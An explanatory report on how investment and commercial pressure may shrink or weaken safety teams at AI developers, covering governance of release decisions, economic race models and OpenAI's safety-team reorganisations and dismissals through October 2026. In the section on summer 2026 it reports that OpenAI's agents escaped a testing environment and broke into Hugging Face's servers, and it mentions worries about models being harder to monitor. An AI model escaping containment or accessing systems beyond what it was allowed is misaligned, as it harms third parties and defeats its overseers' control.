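# Commercial pressure, investors and safety-team cuts at AI developers, and the evidence on whether firms regulate themselves

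## What is a safety team, and what counts as cutting one?

An AI developer is a company that builds advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. A safety team is a group inside a developer whose main job is to study, test for or reduce harm from its models. Some of that harm comes from people who misuse a model, for instance to plan a cyberattack, and some could come from a model that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

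Several developers have dissolved, dispersed or shrunk their safety teams while raising very large sums from investors, and critics suspect a causal link. Testing that suspicion requires clear definitions, because people use "safety team" for several different jobs and "cut" for several different events.

About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running news account of the two founders' legal fight. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, said one group builds guardrails and evaluations, another tests for severe risks, a third works on alignment, a fourth writes the document that sets out how models should behave, and others investigate. Most large developers divide the work in roughly this way, though the names differ.

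### The work, and what it can do to a release

Alignment research is the attempt to make models reliably do what people intend. It produces training methods, so it affects a release mainly through how the model was trained months earlier. An alignment researcher who thinks a finished model is unsafe can usually argue against releasing it but not block the release.

Testing for dangerous capabilities affects a release more directly. Testers check whether a model could, say, help a novice make a biological weapon or automate an attack on a computer network. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. It also sets alert thresholds a little below those levels, so that the company has warning before a model reaches them. A safety framework is a published policy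 of this kind, which specifies the tests, safeguards or pauses that each danger triggers.

Product safeguards are the protections around a model in use. Anthropic (2026) describes a four-layer design: limits on who gets access, automatic filters on questions and answers, slower monitoring for patterns of abuse, and a rapid response when someone gets around the other layers. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments says that its platform safety teams also write usage policies and act against users who break them. Most of this work continues after launch, but unfinished safeguards can delay a launch if the developer's rules require them.

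Ethics and policy staff decide what counts as harm. They write the rules on child safety, medical information or sexual content, and other people test models against those rules. One Google team that attacks the company's own products to find where they break such rules completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026).

Developers differ a good deal on who can stop a release. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff put a new model through automated tests and write up the results. A Safety Advisory Group reads the report, judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which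 has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to oppose a restructuring of OpenAI, on conditions that clarified the committee's powers. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these conditions, including that the committee can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. At OpenAI, then, the chief executive and the board have the power to block a release, while the staff who run the tests advise them.

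Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant release decisions. The officer and the chief executive together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a role in choosing Anthropic's directors, must also approve.

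Google's arrangements are less clear. Google reports that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. Google DeepMind (2025) earlier said that a model with critical capabilities would reach general release only after the "appropriate corporate governance body" approved a written argument for its safety. But the governance section of the 2026 framework is a single paragraph that names no team or post. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section thin, which seems fair because an outsider cannot tell from it which safety staff, if any, can block a release.

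### Six events that headlines merge

From here on, "safety-team cut" means any loss of people, budget, independence or authority by a safety team. At least six different events fit this definition.

- Layoffs: managers end jobs, to save money or because priorities have changed. The people go, and often their work goes with them.
- Dissolving a team and moving its members: the people may all stay. What disappears is a group with its own head, its own agenda and someone to speak for it when managers share out resources. When Kolter discussed the teams OpenAI had dissolved, he said that other teams were doing some of the research, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. "Some" leaves the size of the loss open.
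- Resignations: here the employee decides. People leave in protest, but they also leave for a better offer or to start a company, and a developer can hire replacements.
- Loss of computing power or budget: safety researchers need the same scarce chips as everyone else, and without them they cannot run experiments on large models. Anthropic makes its Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for seeing that the policy gets "sufficient resources", without attaching a figure to the phrase.
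- Loss of authority or reporting line: a team that could approve releases now advises on them, or its head stops reporting to the chief executive and starts reporting to a product manager.
- Dismissal of individuals: a developer fires one or two people, perhaps for misconduct, perhaps for raising an alarm. The headcount barely moves, but colleagues may draw conclusions about what it is safe to say.

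Some of these are much more visible to the press than others. Layoffs make news and people who resign often post about it, but a smaller allocation of chips or a change to the organisation chart may never become public unless someone leaks it. Any tally of cuts based on news reports will therefore overrepresent departures, including some that had nothing to do with safety.

### A team of thirty

An invented example shows how poorly a safety team's headcount can reflect its power. A developer has a safety team of 30: ten alignment researchers, ten testers, eight engineers who build safeguards and two policy writers. The head of the team reports to the chief executive and must sign off on every model before release. A full set of tests takes the ten testers four weeks, or 40 person-weeks.

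In the second year the company replaces everyone who leaves, so the team still has 30 members and the company can truthfully say it has cut no safety jobs. But the head of the team now reports to the head of product, and can recommend against a launch but no longer block it. The launch calendar also allows only one week for testing. In that time ten people can do ten of the 40 person-weeks of work, or a quarter of the tests.

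In the third year a model fails badly in public. The board gives the head of the team back the signature and the four weeks. In the same month, to save money, managers lay off four alignment researchers and both policy writers, and move the eight safeguard engineers into the product group. Sixteen people remain, and news outlets report that the company has lost nearly half its safety team.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
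|---|---|---|---|
| People in the team | 30 | 30 | 16 |
| Share of the tests finished before launch | all | a quarter | all |
| Longest delay the head can impose alone | no limit | none | no limit |

The company has lost alignment research that might have mattered for later models, and its safeguard engineers now answer to people with launch dates to meet, so the third year is not simply better than the second. But both times headcount changed, the change was a misleading guide to who could delay the next release.

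The hypothetical signature resembles the approval that Anthropic's officer gives, and the recommendation resembles the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. A developer can switch from one arrangement to the other by editing a document. Formal power also has limits, because a head of safety who can refuse to sign may hesitate to do so if the chief executive can replace them the next month.

### Who supplies the money

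Outside investment is money from owners or lenders who do not run the developer, given in return for repayment or a share of ownership or revenue. The people and companies that fund a developer want different things from it and have different ways of getting them.

By "investor", most people mean a shareholder, who buys part of the company. Nobody promises to repay the money, so the shareholder gains if the company becomes more valuable and loses if it fails. The shares may carry votes, and a contract may add a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. A lender is owed a fixed sum with interest however well the company does, so it cares mostly that the company survives. Loan terms can restrict what the borrower spends. A customer has no shares or vote but can take its business elsewhere, and one who brings in half the revenue may have more influence than a small shareholder. A parent company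 holds enough votes to choose the directors, so it can set a safety team's budget more or less directly. Google DeepMind, whose parent is Google, does not raise money from outside investors as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

One company can fill several of these roles at once. Microsoft has held shares in OpenAI, supplied its computing power and sold its models.

An investor can also own a large share of a company without controlling it. Under the terms the Delaware Department of Justice announced, OpenAI's nonprofit parent can remove the for-profit company's directors and keeps the sole power to appoint them, so even an investor with a large share could not appoint one.

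That for-profit company is a public benefit corporation, and so is Anthropic. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and a public benefit written into its founding certificate. Directors of an ordinary company have less legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit.

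The duty is loose, however. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under these provisions, only stockholders can sue over the balance, not members of the public. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

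The legal form lets directors spend shareholders' money on safety but does little to make them do so. OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in its settlement with Delaware. On safety and security questions, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not the stockholders' financial interests.

### From promises to law

Self-regulation means that a firm or an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own safety rules. A single firm usually does this through a safety framework. Anthropic describes its own as voluntary and has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, without needing a regulator's agreement.

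Some of the changes have been large. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

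For an industry to regulate itself, firms must agree on common rules and usually set up a body to check on members. AI developers have gone some way towards agreeing on rules. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Seoul promise is a voluntary commitment, which means that breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. By contrast, American stockbrokers must belong to an industry body that can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises that body.

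A binding rule is a legal requirement that a public authority or a court can enforce with penalties. Several stages lie between a firm's own policy and a law that sets the standard.

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's safety framework | The developer | The developer |
| Joint voluntary commitment | Developers, often with governments | Nobody, apart from damage to reputation |
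| Industry body under state supervision | The body, with a regulator's oversight | The body and the regulator |
| Law that makes a firm write and follow its own framework | The developer, within limits set by law | A public authority |
| Law that sets the standard itself | Legislators or a regulator | A public authority or a court |

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act belongs in the fourth row. The European Union's arrangement is mixed because signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI is optional, but the AI Act behind the code is binding. According to GovAI, voluntary frameworks helped shape both, as well as a New York law.

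OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It commits OpenAI to publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. The *Preparedness Framework* also remains in force. It covers, among other things, practices that OpenAI (2026) describes as going beyond current legal requirements, and OpenAI remains free to rewrite those practices.

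## How could investors' money lead to fewer safety staff?

Investors' money could shrink or weaken a safety team even if no investor asks for that. It can make delays more expensive, change what managers are rewarded for, speed up a race with rivals or put different people in charge. Under a tight schedule, small departures from procedure can also become routine. But the company can use the same money to hire testers, and the investment gives it more to lose in an accident.

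### The cost of a month's delay

The opportunity cost of delay is what a firm gives up for each week of safety work before a release. A developer that holds back a finished model loses the subscriptions it would have sold in that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers who do extra testing can also lose market share to less cautious competitors, and the customers they lose may not come back.

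Outside investment can make it more expensive to delay a release for testing. A developer forecasts fast growth to raise money, then spends the money on chips and data centres that it must pay for whether or not the new model is on sale. It now needs the forecast revenue to cover its bills or to persuade investors to put in more. Managers who used to give testers six weeks start asking whether two would be enough, and a company that tests for two weeks may decide it needs fewer testers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) argues that quarterly pressure on public companies to show investors progress leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years, but it does not measure this effect.

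A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to see. A firm tests for t months before release. Without testing, the chance of a serious accident is p0, and testing lowers it to p0·exp(−kt), where k is the speed at which testers find and fix dangers. An accident costs the firm L and each month of delay costs it d. The firm chooses t to make its expected total cost, p0·exp(−kt)·L + d·t, as small as possible. It stops when a little more testing would save exactly as much in expected accident losses as it costs in delay, which gives

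t* = (1/k)·ln(k·p0·L/d),

or zero if that is negative.

Suppose p0 is 0.1, k is 0.5, L is $2 billion and d is $50 million. The first month of testing cuts the chance of an accident from 10% to about 6.1%, which saves the firm $79 million in expected losses, while the delay costs $50 million. A full second month would save only about $48 million. So the firm stops testing after 1.4 months and releases a model with a 5% chance of an accident.

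Much of the damage from an accident might fall on people outside the firm, a cost known as an externality. If an accident would cost $20 billion in total, including the firm's own losses, the best testing period is 6.0 months, which leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident. The firm tests for less than a quarter of that time, even though its managers have judged their own interests perfectly. A company with no outside investors would have the same gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a market failure and adds that firms have even less reason to spend on safety when harms are delayed, spread thinly or hard to trace.

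Now suppose new funding raises the cost of a month's delay to $100 million and changes nothing else. Even the first month of testing now costs more than it saves, so the firm does none, and the chance of an accident goes back up to 10%. On these numbers, the firm has no commercial reason to employ pre-release testers.

### Work that is hard to measure

Even a board that wants safety has trouble rewarding it, because safety is hard to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studied employers who want several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests didn't measure.

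In their main model, how burdensome employees find their work depends only on the total attention they give to all tasks, so a bigger reward for one task pulls attention away from the others. An employer should therefore reward a task less strongly when the tasks competing with it for time are harder to measure. Sometimes a flat wage is best, even when the employer can measure part of the work well.

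A chief executive who answers to investors is in a position similar to the one Holmstrom and Milgrom described, though they were not writing about AI developers. Investors can see revenue, user numbers and launch dates. A safety team succeeds by preventing accidents, but outsiders can't tell whether a year without accidents was due to good testing or luck. If investors judge the chief executive on growth, staff and chips will tend to go to the teams that produce it, and the head of safety will have little visible success to show when budgets are set.

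One remedy in the paper is to give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A separate safety team on fixed salaries roughly follows this arrangement. But someone still has to divide the budget between safety and product, and that person faces the original problem. Employers can also use constraints instead of rewards. A rule that no model ships until the tests are complete protects testing without anyone having to measure its quality, provided managers cannot waive the rule.

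Some safety work does affect sales, because customers complain when it fails. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Such failures hurt the agencies, so they will pay for a safer model. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

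Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophic risks. That limit suggests commercial pressure could change what a safety team does without shrinking it, and headcount might even rise. Staff could move from alignment research, or from testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, to the filters and safeguards that paying customers notice.

### Caution in a race

A developer that delays a release may lose customers, and perhaps the technical lead, to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of this problem.

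In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

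When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team can improve its chance of winning by reducing its safety slightly. The improvement is larger when µ is small, because capability then counts for less. But reducing safety also makes the team's project riskier if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. The two effects balance at s = µ/(e·n), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its project more dangerous.

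The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and µ is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a crowded race is then likely to be a very capable team that had no need to cut corners. Investors can increase the number of teams by funding a new developer or reduce it by backing a merger.

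The second result, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, is that the danger increases when teams know about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to drop precautions to stay ahead. In the model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, although with low enmity and a small µ it can be safer for them to know everyone's capability than only their own.

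Armstrong and colleagues list several simplifications in their model, including that all teams feel the same enmity and that there is no uncertainty about how safe a project is. The model also has no investors, customers or regulators, and no victims outside the teams. Its most serious limitation for studying the effect of investment is that teams can become safer only by slowing down. A real developer with new money can hire testers and speed up at the same time.

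Each team in the 2013 model also chooses only once, which affects the result about knowledge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed continually while watching each other, so a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can expect its rival to speed up as well. If the shared danger is high enough, self-interested firms can keep to a slower pace, but at low danger they race. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. Openness therefore helps in this model but hurts in the 2013 one, and the difference is whether firms have time to respond to what they learn. Developers now release AI models often and study each other's closely, which fits the 2026 paper better, but a race that one sudden breakthrough could settle would be closer to the 2013 model.

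*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI developers. Before accepting another month's delay, each developer requires a reduction in danger 33 times as large as the three would require if they chose a single pace together. Most of the difference comes from competition for a commercial prize. Gan set the strength of that competition to make the model reproduce an assumed racing speed, so the 33-fold figure is not an estimate of real behaviour.

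When one developer in Gan's model slows down, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe. In the main calibration, they partly match a large slowdown. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. If a firm in this model can believably commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school.

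The main difficulty is being believed, and some people in the industry doubt that one firm can do much alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed a petition for a slowdown, as writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

Limited experimental evidence suggests that rivalry itself encourages risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Their unsafe choices reflected early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind, as well as a taste for risk. Because the game was simplified, the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a company.

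Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of going first can cause premature releases, especially when firms rely on similar technology. But a firm may also delay its launch longer than is best for the industry's joint profit, in order to learn from its rivals' experiments.

### New managers and new habits

Investors can also affect who runs the company. Some get votes or a board seat. Others can only refuse to invest again, but directors who expect to need more money have a reason to pick a chief executive who is good at raising it. The new chief executive then hires people with a record of launching and selling products. Many will have come from consumer software, where a bad release usually leads to complaints and a quick fix. When the heads of safety and product disagree about a launch date, the person who decides understands the product side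 much better.

The choice of managers could lead to fewer safety staff even if nobody dislikes safety or takes orders from an investor, and the effect can outlast the investor's stake. But this route has the least theory behind it, since none of the models above covers how managers are chosen. A good commercial manager may also care a lot about avoiding an expensive failure.

Even when the managers stay the same, they can come to accept more risk over time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger and described a "normalization of deviance", in which a practice that breaks safety norms comes to seem normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Engineers had recorded erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. By the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers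 who wanted to wait had to show that flying was unsafe, when those who wanted to fly should have had to show that it was safe.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, identify four mechanisms in research on such failures:

- Pressure to produce makes safety procedures look like obstacles.
- People treat past success as proof of safety.
- Warnings get stuck between departments or levels of management.
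- Outside overseers grow too close to the people they oversee.

Investors would mainly add to the pressure to produce. Managers in this process sincerely believe each launch is safe, whereas those in the testing model above weigh accident losses against delay and knowingly accept some risk. For example, a developer skips one test to meet a launch date, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter list of tests becomes standard.

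Firms can easily cut safety staff because accidents are rare. Suppose a firm drops all its testing and runs a 10% risk of an accident at every launch. It still has a 59% chance of completing five launches without one. Managers could then easily conclude that the testers had never been necessary.

Barkett and colleagues think all four mechanisms are visible at AI developers, but they concede that "consistency is not proof". Resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety frameworks fit their account, but they also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they propose checking whether developers change their rules after new safety information, which would suggest learning, or after moves by competitors, which would suggest drifting standards. They chose their historical cases from disasters, so the cases cannot show how often drift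 leads to one.

### When money makes a developer safer

A financing constraint is a shortage of money that stops a firm from funding things it would otherwise choose to fund. A developer that can barely pay for its chips may put off hiring testers even if it expects them to save money in the long run. Outside investment can remove this constraint.

In the testing model, extra staff raise k, the speed of testing. If k is proportional to the number of testers, doubling the team raises k from 0.5 to 1. The firm still tests for 1.4 months, but the chance of an accident falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the firm halves the original team instead, testing becomes too slow to be worth the delay, so it does none. If new funding doubles both the original testing speed and the cost of delay, the firm tests for half as long and the risk stays at 5%. A shorter testing period alone is therefore weak evidence that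 a developer has become less careful.

Gan finds that racing developers respond to better safety research by going faster, which may cancel some of the benefit. When each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge, the chance of catastrophe would drop from an assumed 75% to 63% if developers kept the same speed. Because they speed up, it drops only to 66%.

Investment also gives a company more to lose. In the earlier case, funding doubled the cost of delay and testing fell to zero. If the firm has also doubled in value, and an accident would cost it $4 billion instead of $2 billion, the best testing period returns to 1.4 months. Similarly, in Gan's equations, doubling both the commercial prize and the value that each developer would keep without winning it leaves the speed of the race unchanged.

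This protection is limited because shareholders can lose no more than they put in, so they do not bear the cost of harm to outsiders beyond the company's value. It also works only if the company expects people to trace an accident back to it and make it pay. According to Grey and Segerie, drug makers rarely compete by cutting safety because they face regulation, liability and buyers who insist on proven medicines.

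Large investors may also watch a company more closely than anyone else outside it. They can ask for test results before they invest, send in their own experts or make part of the money depend on a safety review. But the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described applies to investors too. An investor who gets better revenue figures every month but no better information on safety will probably push managers further towards revenue.

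Theory alone can't determine whether an investor makes AI development safer or more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at a critical number of firms. UChicago Harris explains that with few competitors, extra money can make development safer because firms can afford to spend on safety as well as speed. In the testing model, a firm that tests at all accepts an accident risk of d/(k·L), where d is the cost of delay, k is the speed of testing and L is the firm's own loss from an accident. New money therefore makes its releases more dangerous only if d grows by a larger factor than k·L. These quantities differ between developers and between investors, so only evidence about particular companies can show which has grown faster.

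## What has happened to safety teams at OpenAI?

Since May 2024, OpenAI has closed three groups concerned with the effects of advanced AI, placed its other safety staff under a research executive and split another team's work by subject. It has also dismissed several safety researchers. Its managers describe most of these changes as reorganisation, and in one case they deny that a team closed.

### Superalignment and its share of the chips

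OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI gave the team four years and publicly promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Lawfare notes that this was a substantial commitment because computing power is OpenAI's main expense.

OpenAI's announcement promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that date, with no share of what it might obtain later. If the company's supply of chips then grew tenfold, the team's share would be 2% of the total.

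Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once, moving the remaining members into other research teams. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities had reached a breaking point. He added that in recent months his team had been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that OpenAI was willing to delay a release that had not met its safety standard.

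Lawfare's preferred explanation is that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the team was struggling before the resignations. By Leike's account, it was short of chips even while it had two senior leaders and a public promise of computing power. But neither Leike nor OpenAI said how much the team received, and the promise ran over four years, so managers could have intended to deliver most of it later. OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so there is no way to know whether it would have kept the promise.

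### From about 30 people to 16

At least seven employees working on AGI safety left OpenAI between November 2023, when the board briefly removed Altman, and May 2024, according to The Decoder, which drew on reporting by Vox. OpenAI fired two of the seven, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever, who had been involved in the attempt to remove Altman, so company politics may have mattered as well as leaks or safety.

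The best-known headcount comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached AGI. In August he estimated that the number of people there working mainly on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16. He told Fortune (2024) that he could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

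This is one critic's estimate, made four months after he left, and OpenAI published no count to check it against. Kokotajlo had no obvious financial motive, since he had given up shares worth most of his family's wealth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise the company. His figure also covers only AGI safety. By October, Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's "safety-focused staff" had left. That phrase sounds like it describes a much larger group, because it could include the people who build content filters and act against abusive users.

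Several of the people who left continued the same kind of work elsewhere. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, a well-funded rival, and Sutskever started his own company.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on its own and the world's readiness for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and the company closed the team and moved its members to other groups. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and nor was the world. He wanted more independence and freedom to publish than a company could give him. He also complained of corner-cutting on safety, without singling out OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

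In February 2026 OpenAI closed another group, Mission Alignment, and reassigned its six or seven members. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. This is fairly plausible here, because the group mostly explained OpenAI's mission to employees and the public and did not test models. Journalists disagree on whether to count it as a safety team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) leaves it out of a list of safety structures that OpenAI has dismantled. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* includes it among the predecessors of the team that OpenAI reorganised that summer.

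Two departures the same month were more directly connected to revenue. OpenAI fired a top safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report that KFGO summarised. The company said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". A researcher also resigned that week because she thought ChatGPT's new advertising strategy could lead to manipulation of users. Her resignation is the clearest case at OpenAI of someone leaving over a specific way of making money. The dismissal would be a stronger case if the company's stated reason were untrue, but the public evidence does not settle whether it was.

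### The summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety teams into its research organisation. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told employees in a memo that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whom he gave the new title of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second such merger in less than two years.

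Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever before. So, by management's own account, the faster release schedule contributed to the merger. Chen presented the merger as a way for safety staff to keep up with that schedule rather than as a way to save money, and he said that the demands on safety were increasing.

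A larger dispute followed over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. The team had already been through several changes. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. When his successor left the team in 2025, a spokesperson said several teams now shared preparedness work. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.

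The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

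In both accounts, OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a team. OpenAI's denial is reasonable if a team is people doing the same work under a common manager, but if a team needs a leader who works on nothing else, the spokesperson did not identify one, since Jain is responsible for all of OpenAI's safety systems. The safest description is that OpenAI split up the team's work and disputes that it closed the team.

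The timing attracted suspicion. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. It was also preparing to go public at a valuation that CTech says could be around $1 trillion. Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora. One person told the Financial Times there was "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not focused enough.

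The only evidence connecting the share sale to the Preparedness change is that they came at about the same time, and OpenAI was also changing much else. A company preparing a share sale does have reasons to look simple and efficient. According to The Next Web, Business Insider counted twelve executives who left in 2026, including some from the commercial side. Without departure rates for the rest of the company, it is hard to tell whether safety staff left unusually often.

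### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures.

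A week later, the dismissed researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking information to The Information, a news site, about the design of OpenAI's newest models, which had raised concerns that the models would be harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts. They wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that managers might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access. They asked OpenAI to keep its commitments to place outside safety auditors inside the company, keep its models monitorable, and let its researchers talk openly with others in the field.

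Each also gave a separate account:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in speech but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes.
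- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models monitorable. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that its decisions to fire the three researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed. The company also praised their work and said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. A spokesperson had alleged a "pattern of misconduct", but OpenAI did not tell TechCrunch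 which policies the three had broken.

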